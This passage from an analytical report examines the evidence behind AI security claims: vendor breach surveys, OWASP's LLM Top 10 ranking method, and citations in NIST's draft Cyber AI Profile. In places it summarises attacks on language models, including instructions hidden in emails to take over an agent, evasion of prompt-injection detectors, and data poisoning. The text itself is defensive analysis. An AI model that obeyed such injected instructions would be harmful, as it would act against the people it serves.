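| HiddenLayer, press release | Companies of 150 IT security and data science leaders | "Identified breaches to their AI" | Year before March 2024 |
| HiddenLayer, download page | Companies | "Have already faced AI breaches" | No period |
| Tech.co, headline | Businesses | "Have Faced AI Security Breaches" | No period |
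| Braidwood | Organisations | "Identified AI-related security breaches" | "Past year", in April 2026 |
| AI for Orgs | Enterprises | "AI-related security incident" | 2025 |

The 2025 version could be the same number with a new year and attribution. It could also be a separate Teleport result that happens to match, but AI for Orgs doesn't give the sample or survey question needed to tell which. IBM is an unlikely source because its own 2025 survey found that 13% of organisations had suffered breaches of AI models or applications and another 8% didn't know, according to Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* (2025). The 77% figure is not usable as evidence about 2025 until someone produces the survey behind it.

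Even the sample size changed in the press. Carrier Management (2024) reported that HiddenLayer's survey had 50 respondents. With 50 answers, each counts for two percentage points, so the result can't be 77%. With 150, 115 or 116 yes answers would round to 77%.

The 77% figure is less sensitive to a single false answer than McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate because it counts companies instead of adding up losses. One false answer among the 150 respondents changes it by less than a percentage point. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven points either way.

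The bigger doubts are about who answered and what they counted as a breach. HiddenLayer reports that the companies had an average of 1,689 AI models in production. The survey may have reached unusually heavy users of AI, or a few huge answers may have pulled up the average. One person claiming 100,000 models would have raised it by 667. The press release doesn't give the median, define a breach or quote the question. A company that found malware in a downloaded model and deleted it could reasonably have said that it had been breached or that it hadn't.

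A year later, HiddenLayer (2025) announced that "AI breaches" were "on the rise". In a survey of 250 IT leaders, 74% definitely knew of an AI breach at their organisation in 2024, up from 67% the year before. Compared with the 77% reported earlier, however, 74% would be a fall. Maybe 67% had been certain the first time and another 10% had only suspected a breach, but the release doesn't explain the difference. With samples this small, a rise from 67% to 74% could easily be chance. The release is also dated March 2024, apparently a misprint for 2025, so later writers could easily cite the wrong year.

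Other surveys found much lower rates. In May 2024 HackerOne, which sells security testing, reported that a third of IT and security professionals said their organisation had had an AI-related security incident in the past year (Industry Today, *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident*, 2024). IBM's figure was only 13%, even though its series studies organisations that have had a data breach. Alston & Bird (2026) describe the latest sample as 602 organisations that had experienced a security incident. Differences in how the surveys define a breach and choose respondents probably explain most of the range from 13% to 77%, which is too wide for sampling error to explain. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to any one company's chance of an attack.

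### What surveys can measure

Surveys are more reliable when respondents know the answer first-hand. A security manager knows whether this year's budget includes money for protecting AI, but may not know whether an attacker got in. HiddenLayer's finding that 94% of respondents had budgeted for AI security in 2024 is more believable than its 77% figure for breaches, even though the same people answered both questions.

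Surveys can also record plans and beliefs. In July 2026, IBM announced that 85% of organisations in a follow-up survey planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI could do in cyberattacks (AAP, *IBM Study*). The figure helps forecast demand, though some of those plans will fall through. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports a belief about attackers. Victims know how much damage an attack did, but they rarely see the tools behind it or know how the same attack would have gone without AI.

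Measuring crime itself takes a larger and more careful survey. Herley helped to run one a decade after criticising the industry's estimates. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 11,953 people in the US about their own experiences. Companies would be harder to survey this way, because one employee has to answer for a whole organisation and may have reasons to keep a breach quiet.

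## How OWASP ranks AI security risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is probably the best-known list of AI security risks. Its order depends mainly on a vote among people who work in the field, and they can only vote on what they have seen or heard about. Vendor surveys have the same weakness. In August 2026 OWASP gave some weight to recorded incidents for the first time. Voters put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone.

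### From the web list to the LLM list

The top-ten format comes from OWASP's list for web applications. Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote the first version when most developers knew little about securing a website. Steve Wilson's O'Reilly book chapter, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, dates it to 2001, but Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained* and OWASP itself date it to 2003. The list is short enough for a busy developer to read in one sitting, and OWASP updates it every few years, which made it a handy checklist for auditors and buyers. Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, now tells readers that following the list supports regulatory compliance.

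The web list later came to rely on data, with more than 40 partner organisations contributing to the 2021 edition, according to OWASP (2024). Eight of its ten categories came from those data and two from a survey of practitioners. The contributors mostly counted flaws that testers had found in applications. Such counts measure how common a flaw is but not how often attackers exploit it.

The LLM list started with much less. In the spring of 2023 Wilson found plenty of research on AI security but little organised work on language models. He collected papers and blog posts, summarised them with ChatGPT, then gave it a few entries from the web list and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in the same format. Wilson sent the draft to Williams, then chief technology officer of Contrast Security, to find out if it looked novel and worth pursuing. "I didn't tell Jeff that my list was primarily machine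 generated," Wilson writes. Williams encouraged him.

Williams's reaction shows that the draft looked plausible to an expert, but this is weak evidence because language models are good at producing plausible lists. Contributors to the first edition then wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. The machine-written draft matters less because hundreds of people argued over it, though it may still have influenced which threats they thought of first.

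For the next major revision, the team asked security practitioners which new risks its data might be missing, as Wilson explained in an interview reposted on malware.news. Brainstorming and more voting followed. The resulting 2025 list, published in November 2024, had two new entries. One covered systems that search a company's documents and pass the relevant passages to a model. The other, which OWASP says its community had strongly requested, covered leaks of the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Contributors also broadened "denial of service" into "unbounded consumption", to include attacks that run up a company's bill, and expanded the entry on "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

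Many of the people involved work for companies with an interest in the subject. Wilson, who led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, Constantin (2026) advises readers to treat a column by Wilson as coming from both a project leader and a vendor's executive. Sandy Dunn, who explained the 2025 changes with Lambros in ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, is a consultant and teaches at Boise State University. People with such jobs see more attacks than most, so the project would lose much of its expertise if it excluded them.

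### Harang's objections to the remedies

The contributors voted on the risks but not on the remedies each entry recommends, and some remedies in the 2025 list look technically wrong.

In January 2025, Rich Harang reviewed the entries in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*. He had contributed to the previous version of the list but not to this one, and was glad the list existed. He called prompt injection "the fundamental vulnerability" of LLM applications and found that entry solid. He also approved of the advice on excessive agency, though he would have renamed that entry "Failure to Implement Least Privilege".

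The entry on sensitive information was weaker. It recommended homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without being able to read it. This protects a customer from a dishonest server operator, but the entry was about users who extract secrets by asking the model questions, and they receive readable answers however the server handles the data. Harang saw similar mismatches in other entries. The one on unbounded consumption suggested watermarking a model's output, which doesn't stop anyone from running up a bill or copying the model.

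To counter data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, the list recommended tracking versions of that data. It left out the remedy Harang considered most important, controlling who can change the data. Without that control, cleaning a dataset achieves little because the attacker can corrupt it again.

Harang also objected to the name "system prompt leakage". He argued that developers should assume anyone can read the system prompt, so the danger is that they put secrets in it or rely on it to enforce security. The entry listed enforcing security outside the model as its fourth remedy, and he thought it should be first. In 2026 OWASP renamed the entry "hidden context exposure" and told developers to design on the assumption that users can discover hidden context. The new wording fixes much of what Harang complained about, though his criticism may have had nothing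 to do with the change.

These objections are one specialist's opinion, as Harang stressed, but several are easy to check by reasoning. The homomorphic encryption advice got through a process that involved more than 500 experts by OWASP's count, most of whom probably never reviewed that paragraph closely.

### Sponsors, the product directory and the donated standard

OWASP announced a sponsorship programme with the 2025 list. The OWASP Foundation gives the project some operational support, but its resources are limited. Companies could become Gold or Silver sponsors, or join at a Corporate level if they already sponsored OWASP as a whole. OWASP told them that sponsoring would strengthen their reputation as a "thought leader" and give them insight into industry trends. The first eleven sponsors, all of which sell security products or services, were Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Synack, Mend.io,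 Securiti, HiddenLayer, Lakera, Prompt Security, PromptArmor, Lasso Security and Pangea Security. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) added F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo in September 2026.

Some of the companies that pay for the project also help write the list. PromptArmor said in 2024 that it contributed "novel threat intelligence" to it, and Lasso Security and Palo Alto Networks have also described themselves as contributors. Any claim that a sponsor has changed a rank or a remedy to suit its products is only an inference.

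Vendors could influence the ranking without anyone acting in bad faith. Someone who works on prompt injection every day will probably rank it high because they believe it matters. If many voters have jobs like that, the result will lean towards the risks that companies already sell products for. Publishing the votes by type of employer would help show whether this happens, because readers could compare the votes of bank and hospital staff with those of vendor staff.

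A high rank for a risk that a sponsor's product addresses is poor evidence that the sponsor influenced the ranking, because there are now so many sponsors that almost any order would please one of them. Lakera built its business on filtering prompt injection and had reason to welcome that risk's first-place ranking. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, used OWASP's 2026 announcement to praise the higher ranking of excessive agency.

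The 2026 edition mainly advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit what happens next, often by removing tools and permissions. This may cost nothing, which also makes it less likely that sponsors dictate the advice. Vendors can still use it to sell products. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* agrees that most of the work uses methods security teams have had for twenty years. It then argues that companies must first find all their AI components, and ends with a list of Mend.io products that includes a tool for finding them.

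OWASP also publishes a directory of security products. In December 2025 the OWASP GenAI Security Project described the part on agents as a quarterly, "peer-reviewed" map of open-source and commercial tools. The version announced in September 2026 is interactive and also covers generative AI and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The directory helps buyers find products that claim to address a risk. A salesperson could easily present a listing as an endorsement, though it is not evidence that the product works.

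The same September announcement introduced the Agent Control Standard, which despite its name is only a framework. It is meant to help companies enforce limits on agents while they run. The OWASP GenAI Security Project wrote that it "has been donated" to the project but did not name the donor. WitnessAI's chief executive praised it in the announcement, but that doesn't show that WitnessAI donated it. The donor's identity matters because a company whose product already works as the document prescribes would have a head start over its rivals.

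### The 2026 ranking

OWASP released the 2026 edition in early August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the date as 4 August. Eric (2026) found 3 August on OWASP's download page and 4 August on the cover, as described in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* on a Taiwanese technology site, and a week later the PDF listed its date as undetermined. Meanwhile, the project's main page still presented the 2025 list as the latest, so anyone who checked only that page would have cited an outdated ranking.

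The project's leaders gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and found that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to use. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security vendor, that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect the decision. The vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter, because the leaders feared that one noisy year of data might override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

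Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists every change to the Top 10. Invicti, which sells application security testing, says excessive agency climbed the most, but unbounded consumption rose further.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Now includes instructions in images, audio or an agent's memory |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Vote and records agreed |
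| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Both pointed to damage by agents |
| Supply chain (unsafe models, software or data from others) | 3 | 4 | Now includes misplaced trust in downloaded files |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Now includes sabotage of fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Focus moved to requests that cost the attacker little and the victim a lot |
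| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Records placed it far higher than voters did |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Now includes tool descriptions and retrieved policies |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in document search for models) | 8 | 9 | Same scope |
| Improper output handling (passing a model's output unchecked to other software) | 5 | 10 | Wider scope despite the fall |

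"Incident" is a loose word for these records. A vulnerability database lists reported flaws, which may include some that no attacker ever used. A database of AI harms can include cases in which a model was wrong without being attacked. The combined ranking therefore depends on how many records came from each kind of database.

This matters most for misinformation. Harang doubted that it was a security risk at all. OWASP takes it more seriously because a model's answers now trigger other actions. In Invicti's example, an assistant invents a flaw in a company's code and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer wastes three hours on it. Misinformation may well be common, but it would also rank high simply because a harm database collects this sort of case. Mend.io goes further and writes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The ranking can't support this, because it reflects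 the number of cases, not their cost.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the rise of excessive agency in OWASP's ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting it could make it less secure. This is a fair warning against cutting permissions blindly, but it conflicts less with OWASP's entry than it seems to, because the entry is about permissions beyond what the task requires. An agent doesn't need to send payments or read personnel files to repair its own code, though it does need access to that code.

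### Working out the weighting

The obvious way to combine the vote and the records is to average the two ranks:

score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the records

The risk with the lowest score ranks first. Prompt injection came first in the vote and somewhere below tenth in the records. If it was 12th in the records, its score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. A risk that came second in both would score 2.0 and rank above it.

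Sensitive information disclosure seems to be such a risk, since Invicti calls it the one entry where the vote and the data fully agree. The result doesn't depend on placing prompt injection 12th. In 11th place, the best position outside the top ten, it would still score 3.5. If voters put sensitive information disclosure second, it would have to be ninth or lower in the records to score worse than 3.5, and ranks that far apart would not be agreement. OWASP's rule therefore can't be a plain average of ranks.

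ReversingLabs gives the fullest account of the method, including the weights and the reasons for them, but doesn't give a formula. It reports that the quarter-weight is enough to move an entry "by a tier" when the vote and the records are far apart. This doesn't explain why prompt injection ranks first either. Its places in the vote and the records were at least ten apart, so a rule that moved entries by tiers should have pushed it down.

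OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks. In an invented example, each risk gets up to 100 points from the vote and up to 100 from the records. If prompt injection got 100 from the vote and 5 from the records, its total would be 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 5 = 76.25. Sensitive information disclosure, with 60 and 95, would get 68.75 and stay second. But if voters had given it 80 points, it would have come first with 83.75. Under such a rule, the order depends on how far ahead prompt injection was in the vote, which a list of ranks doesn't show.

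The leaders may also have kept prompt injection first by judgement. Invicti writes that the strength of existing defences is "the main reason" it holds the top spot, while ReversingLabs says the balance between vote and data determines every final rank. If a fixed formula set the ranks, the explanation about defences came afterwards and had no effect on the result. If the explanation did affect the result, somebody adjusted the ranking by hand, which could be reasonable but is not a 75/25 weighting. Anyone with the vote totals, the number of records per risk and the formula could repeat the calculation to check whether the ranking was adjusted.

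### Why prompt injection is rare in the records

OWASP explains the low count this way, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The leaders call this a "defense effect".

The reasoning is sound in principle. A country that vaccinates nearly everyone against measles will have few cases, and this wouldn't show that measles is harmless. But we know measles is dangerous because it spreads quickly among unvaccinated people. For prompt injection, the equivalent evidence would come from systems with weak defences, and a low overall count can't provide it.

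Other explanations fit the same count. Attackers might rarely use prompt injection because stolen passwords and unpatched software work better for them. The attacks might also be common but poorly recorded. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, whereas prompt injection exploits a weakness that all language models share, so a report may not fit the format. Or the attacks might be recorded under another category. A classifier that had to choose one category for EchoLeak, for example, could reasonably have picked sensitive information disclosure, because the hidden prompts led to a data leak.

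There is good evidence that public databases miss many security problems. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected more than 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share AI models and code. A classifier picked out 312,868 that seemed to be about security. Only 320 of these, about one in a thousand, were linked to an entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The true number of security discussions is somewhat lower, since 13% of the posts the researchers checked by hand were not about security, but correcting for this barely changes the gap. Underreporting on this scale affects every risk, however, so it explains prompt injection's low rank only if people report prompt injection even less than other problems.

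The researchers then read and coded 753 of the discussions. The most common problem, in 35% of posts, was incompatible software that crashed or became unstable, which counts as a security issue only under the study's broad definition. Unsafe dependencies (packages written by others) appeared in 24%, and flaws that let attackers run code or do something similar appeared in 23%. Problems with prompts and other model inputs appeared in under 8%. So prompt injection was not a leading topic among these developers either, although the study covered models available in January 2025, before agents became so widespread.

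The same study casts some doubt on the idea that defences are strong. Fixes for unsafe dependencies appeared in almost as many posts as the problems did, but the researchers found few concrete solutions for models, and only about 4% of posts suggested safer prompts or content filters. However, the developers in the sample were working on open projects, while OWASP's claim is about "mature" security teams, whose work is mostly private. Strong defences could be preventing incidents at a large bank and almost nowhere else, but then the many less careful companies should be producing plenty of incidents.

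Three observations would help to separate the explanations:

| Observation | If strong defences explain the low count | If attackers rarely try | If the records are filed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts logged by well-defended systems | Many, nearly all blocked | Few | Many |
| Successful attacks on similar systems with weak defences | Many | Few | Many |
| Original cause of recorded leaks and harmful actions | Seldom prompt injection | Seldom prompt injection | Often prompt injection |

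The last row is the easiest to check because OWASP already has the 6,639 records. Several people could reread a random sample of the leaks and look for an injected instruction at the start of each. For the second row, researchers could set up decoy agents with fake data and no defences and count the attacks. Instructions hidden in images, audio and video offer another test, because Invicti calls this route "mostly undefended". If defences keep the numbers down, successful attacks by this route should become common as more products accept such files. If these attacks stay rare, that would be evidence against the explanation.

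The defence effect is a reasonable guess that OWASP has not tested. Invicti takes the low count for prompt injection as a sign that defences work, and the high count for misinformation as a sign that people underestimate the risk. If a high count and a low count can both justify ranking a risk higher, the records can't be used to show that the voters were wrong. The defence effect also does not easily explain why sensitive information disclosure ranked high in the records, since companies work hard to prevent leaks too.

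There is still a case for keeping prompt injection in the top ten that doesn't depend on incident counts. David C, writing for Britain's NCSC, argues that a model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. The right rank also depends on what defences the reader already has. A developer with none needs to know how dangerous a risk is without them, and first place is easy to justify on that basis. A company that already limits its agents tightly should care more about the risk that remains, and might do more good by spending money to counter misinformation.

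The counts are even less informative about remedies. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders say they now have evidence to support their advice to limit the damage. The records may show that AI systems often fail, but OWASP would have to compare systems with and without limits to show that limits reduce the damage.

### The separate list for agents

OWASP's work on agents began with a guide published in February 2025, which listed 15 threats that Databricks later reused. The guide was the first in a series, and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed in December 2025. The OWASP GenAI Security Project released the Top 10 with a practical guide to building agents and FinBot, a deliberately insecure application on which people can practise attacks.

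According to the 2026 LLM list, the LLM list covers a model that works as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools to use and a memory that lasts between sessions. A program that only scores CVs would fall under the LLM list. If it could also email candidates and remember earlier applicants, its developer would need the agentic list as well. Mend.io sensibly suggests classifying each system by whether it can call tools, whether it remembers anything and what it can change.

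The boundary between OWASP's LLM and agentic lists is still blurred, because excessive agency is third on the LLM list although mostly a problem with agents. OWASP handles this with cross-references. It also put all its links to other frameworks in one appendix, which matches the ten risks to specific versions of nine documents. Three of the nine are OWASP's own, including the agentic list, and two come from NIST, which cites OWASP in turn.

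## How outside documents enter NIST guidance

NIST cites OWASP's lists in its guidance, and it cites Databricks even more often. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 recommends 106 outcomes and cites Databricks' numbered controls beside 103 of them. These citations don't show that a vendor wrote much of the guidance, because much of the advice is older than Databricks and many entries contain no AI-specific advice for a reference to support. The bigger problem is that readers can't tell what each outside document contributed.

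### The drafting steps

The profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary list of outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its software. For each outcome, Megas and colleagues describe what changes when an organisation runs AI systems ("Secure"), uses AI to protect itself ("Defend") or faces attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

Companies could contribute at every step so far:

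| Step | How a company could contribute | What NIST made public |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, February 2025 | Send its views | The paper |
| Workshop, April 2025 | Attend and speak | A blog post of "reflections" |
| Three working sessions, August and September 2025 | Argue for priorities, one focus area at a time | Materials on the event pages |
| Literature review, still under way in December 2025 | Publish something the drafters find useful | A list of 52 references |
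| Preliminary draft, open for comment from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Send written comments and suggest references | The draft; comments are subject to release under freedom of information law |
| Second workshop, 14 January 2026 | Attend and discuss the draft | A summary report |
| Three online sessions, April and May 2026 | Give detailed technical input | Dates and topics on the project page |

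NIST will use the comments to write an initial public draft, and expects that the text may change significantly before the final version.

The literature review requires the least effort from a company, which doesn't have to attend anything or even know that NIST is writing a profile. A free white paper with numbered controls is easy to cite, and the drafters may have found the Databricks framework convenient. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is also in the reference list, but no entry in the tables cites it. Megas and colleagues don't explain why they treated the two documents differently.

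Contributions at the meetings are harder to trace. The acknowledgements thank "many stakeholders across sectors" without naming them. The draft also cites NIST's own blog post about the April workshop as a reference for four of the outcomes. A suggestion that a vendor's employee made in April could therefore have appeared in the December draft with a citation to NIST and without the vendor's name.

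### What a reference means

For each outcome, the tables give general advice, followed by a cell for each of the three focus areas. Every cell has a proposed priority, where 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues stress does not mean low. Most cells also contain advice and a list of "Example Informative References".

Megas and colleagues give three purposes for these references. The documents "informed" the advice and the priorities, they may help an organisation achieve the outcome, and they can show an organisation where it already does so. A document may help a Databricks customer find the right setting without having influenced NIST. The tables don't mark which purpose each reference serves, and none of the three requires evidence that a control works.

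The priorities have an even looser basis. Megas and colleagues call setting them "a subjective exercise" that relies on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. Such an exercise is probably the only way to rank 106 outcomes when so few of them have been tested in good experiments. But it means that a priority of "1" is an expert opinion, much like a high rank in OWASP's vote, except that OWASP disclosed how much weight the vote had.

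### Counting the references

The table below shows how many outcomes include each source in their example references. Each outcome counts once per source, even if the source appears in it several times. The table groups all OWASP projects under OWASP. The research papers are those the tables link to directly, so NIST's own taxonomy of attacks has a separate line.

| Source | Outcomes that cite it, out of 106 |
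|---|---|
| Databricks AI Security Framework | 103 |
| *Threat Landscape 2025*, from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 98 |
| OWASP | 81 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 70 |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2) | 45 |
| Research papers | 44 |

The three outcomes without a Databricks reference concern budgets, updates to policy and reviews of strategy.

This count overstates the role of research, because 36 of the 44 outcomes that cite a research paper cite the same one, a framework for evaluating how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. That paper comes from Google DeepMind, so the most cited research paper in the tables is also from a vendor. It is a sensible source on what attackers might do with AI, but it can't show that a particular defence works.

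The reference list gives a different impression, with research papers making up 23 of its 52 items and company documents only eight: the Databricks framework, two publications from Google, and one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, XBOW and the consultancy Wipro. The main text cites Anthropic's report on an AI-run espionage campaign, and the tables cite Databricks. The other six appear only in the list, which also includes OWASP's directory of security products. Megas and colleagues write that everything on the list informed the profile, but readers can't tell what they took from XBOW's blog post, or whether the profile would differ without it.

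Many of the citations are also too broad to check. The tables repeatedly cite ENISA's whole threat report without a page or section, and one cell cites only "OWASP (all)". In the Defend column, Databricks' control 50 appears beside 21 of the 31 governance outcomes, which range from understanding the organisation's mission to checking suppliers. One control is unlikely to be specifically relevant to all of these. The drafters may have worked through the tables by topic and pasted in the same references, much as Databricks attached the same seven controls to most of its threats to agents.

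The only entry that the tables cite by name from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is "LLM03 Supply Chain". They cite it dozens of times, even beside the outcome on the organisation's mission. They never cite the entry on prompt injection by name, although OWASP ranks that risk first. The number LLM03 has since gone out of date, because the third entry in OWASP's 2026 edition is excessive agency.

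Some of this is carelessness in an early draft. One cell cites Databricks controls "35-339", although the highest control number elsewhere in the tables is 64. The introduction cites a paper about drones recovering from attacks as a source on current risk management practice. An editor can fix these errors in an afternoon, but working out which references influenced the advice will take longer.

### From NIST's outcome to the evidence

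PR.AA-05, the entry on access permissions, is a good example because its advice is important. Its outcome is that an organisation sets, enforces and reviews permissions, and gives people and systems only the access they need. Megas and colleagues apply this to AI agents, which should get only the permissions their role requires. They give the entry priority 1 under Secure because AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways and may need new policies.

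The Secure cell cites 23 Databricks controls, along with OWASP, ATLAS, ENISA, NIST's taxonomy and two research papers. The last of the Databricks controls, number 64, gives the same advice as NIST and links to instructions for Databricks' own product, Unity Catalog. Databricks gives no figures to show that its guidelines work.

The chain of citations therefore leads from NIST to a product manual. But the advice to grant minimal access follows from how permissions work, so it doesn't depend on Databricks. Security specialists have recommended it for decades, and NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, has an entry for it that the draft also cites. Databricks maps its framework to NIST's publications, so it probably got the idea from NIST, which then cited Databricks for it, and the two sources are not independent support.

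The most useful evidence in the cell is probably one of the research papers, *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* by William Hackett and colleagues, which tests attacks that evade prompt injection detectors. If attackers can get past the filter, what the agent can do afterwards matters more. This is a reason to give permissions a high priority, and David C makes the same argument for Britain's NCSC. Readers of the draft would have to work it out themselves, because the paper appears as a bare link near the end of a long list.

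Whether companies can carry out the advice remains untested. An agent that books travel, answers email and updates a customer database needs a lot of access to be useful, and a busy administrator may grant it everything. None of the references for this outcome is obviously a study of how often companies that adopt such a policy end up with tighter permissions, or of how much damage those permissions prevent.

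### References with no advice to support

The only advice in 48 of the 106 Secure cells is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Megas and colleagues use this phrase when they found nothing special about AI and an ordinary security programme is enough. All but one of these cells still list AI-specific sources, and 37 cite Databricks.

The most striking entry is the one on protecting data as it travels across a network. Its Secure cell cites 31 Databricks controls but contains no AI-specific advice. The controls may have informed the priority, which is 3, but concluding that nothing has changed probably didn't require so many. More likely, they are there to help Databricks customers look up which controls relate to this outcome.

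That would be a legitimate use, but it makes the total of 103 a poor measure of influence. The total measures how widely someone matched Databricks' controls to NIST's outcomes. These matches, like the mappings in Databricks' own spreadsheet, are not evidence that a control works.

In a few places the matching looks strained. The Secure cell on protecting equipment from environmental threats, such as fire or flood, cites only two Databricks controls, and the one on including cybersecurity in human resources practices cites only one. A data company's framework may contain useful guidance on either subject, but it seems an unlikely first source.

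### Claims about AI tools

The references matter more in the Defend column because it contains claims about how well products work. Five entries on detecting attacks state that AI improves monitoring by spotting unusual patterns faster than humans and other automated tools. Others state that AI catches credential misuse that older rules might miss. Companies that sell AI security tools make similar claims and would benefit from quoting NIST in their marketing.

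These claims may well be true. Software can read logs faster than a person, and AI models have improved a great deal since the draft came out. But a fast tool is nearly useless if it raises a thousand false alarms an hour, so a buyer needs to know how many attacks it finds and how many false alarms it raises, compared with the tool already in place.

The five entries cite Databricks controls, ENISA's threat report, ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and the Google DeepMind paper on attackers' abilities. These references are a weak basis for a comparison like this. The reference list also includes a paper on detecting threats with AI, but none of the five entries cites it.

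Elsewhere Megas and colleagues advise organisations to measure what is missing here, by regularly reviewing whether AI defences reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, and how often staff override the AI. They also tell organisations to check that an AI defence is mature enough before deploying it. But their example of "technology readiness" is a post on Google Cloud's product blog that introduces AI features for threat intelligence, and a product announcement is not good evidence that a product is ready.

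### NIST's taxonomy and its agent tests

NIST also has better evidence available, including its own taxonomy of attacks on AI, AI 100-2. The current edition, published in March 2025, covers both attacks and the measures against them. A reader who doubts that an attack is possible can usually go from the taxonomy to a study in which researchers tried it. Like OWASP's lists, though, the taxonomy may include attacks that are well documented in the laboratory but rare outside it.

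The draft profile cites the taxonomy beside 45 outcomes and Databricks beside more than twice as many. It doesn't specify sections of the taxonomy, so readers who follow the citation still have to search for the relevant attack.

NIST has also tested AI agents directly. In January 2025 its AI Safety Institute described experiments in which testers tried to take over an agent using instructions hidden in emails and other data. The strongest attack from an existing test set succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for the model behind the agent, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. This was close to an adaptive test, and it shows that testing with a fixed list of attacks can make an agent seem much more secure than it is.

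This result is directly relevant to several parts of the profile, especially the advice on agents' permissions and on testing AI before deployment. The profile's 52 references include OWASP's product directory but not this result. NIST could improve the next draft considerably just by citing its own experiments.

### The case for NIST's approach

The profile is voluntary, and Megas and colleagues call it an early draft and ask for criticism. They warn that the literature review is unfinished, and many cells in the Thwart column contain only a note that references are still to come. If the drafters waited for controlled studies of all 106 outcomes, they would publish nothing for years, and companies would keep relying on vendors' white papers without NIST's version to compare them with.

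NIST also disclaims any endorsement of the products and materials it names. The disclaimer seems to be standard wording for its laboratory reports, since it refers to identifying equipment and software to specify an "experimental procedure". It still applies, so a Databricks salesperson who presented the 103 citations as NIST's approval would be misrepresenting them.

Readers who summarise the draft don't always repeat its disclaimer. In a summary for companies, Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, explained that the draft provides references for how an organisation might achieve the outcomes. Its examples, all in one sentence, include technical papers, ENISA's report, a NIST publication and the Databricks framework. The summary is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the Databricks controls refer to a product the company sells, or that NIST endorses none of the materials. A client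 who read only the summary could easily think all four had the same standing.

Perhaps the best argument for NIST's approach is that it shows its references. If Megas and colleagues had left them out, outsiders could not have counted the Databricks citations or noticed how many of the research citations are to the DeepMind paper. OWASP often gives fewer references for the remedies it recommends.

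They also asked commenters which guidelines, standards or mappings to add, why, and how to prioritise them. Asking for reasons is better than only collecting titles, but the question is about documents that commenters already use, and a company can use a framework for years without learning whether it prevents attacks. Large vendors also have staff who can write detailed comments, while a small hospital probably doesn't. NIST could instead ask what happened to organisations that followed each document. It could also mark each reference as a source of the advice, help with carrying it out, or evidence that it works. Very few references would be marked as evidence at first, which would be useful to know.

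### The comments and the January workshop

NIST is still reviewing the comments, and it thanks the commenters on its project page but doesn't post their comments there. Readers would have to file a freedom of information request to find out whether Databricks defended its place in the tables or whether a rival asked for one. If NIST published the comments with the next draft, readers could compare each new reference with the comment that proposed it.

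The January workshop is more fully documented. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants from government, industry and academia discussed governance, how attackers can reach AI systems, and opportunities to use AI in defence. They also wanted consistent terms for AI, more specific guidance based on risk, and resources such as worked use cases. NIST posted the report's abstract in August, nearly seven months after the workshop.

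Another theme was whether the profile could stay stable. The OWASP references show why this is hard, since one number went out of date within eight months. A framework that cites others by number must either specify the edition each time or change whenever they do. The abstract does not list evidence quality among the workshop's main themes, though someone may have raised it.

### The control overlays and the new name

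NIST is writing a second, more detailed set of guidance as overlays to SP 800-53, its catalogue of hundreds of security controls. For each overlay, NIST selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes five planned overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

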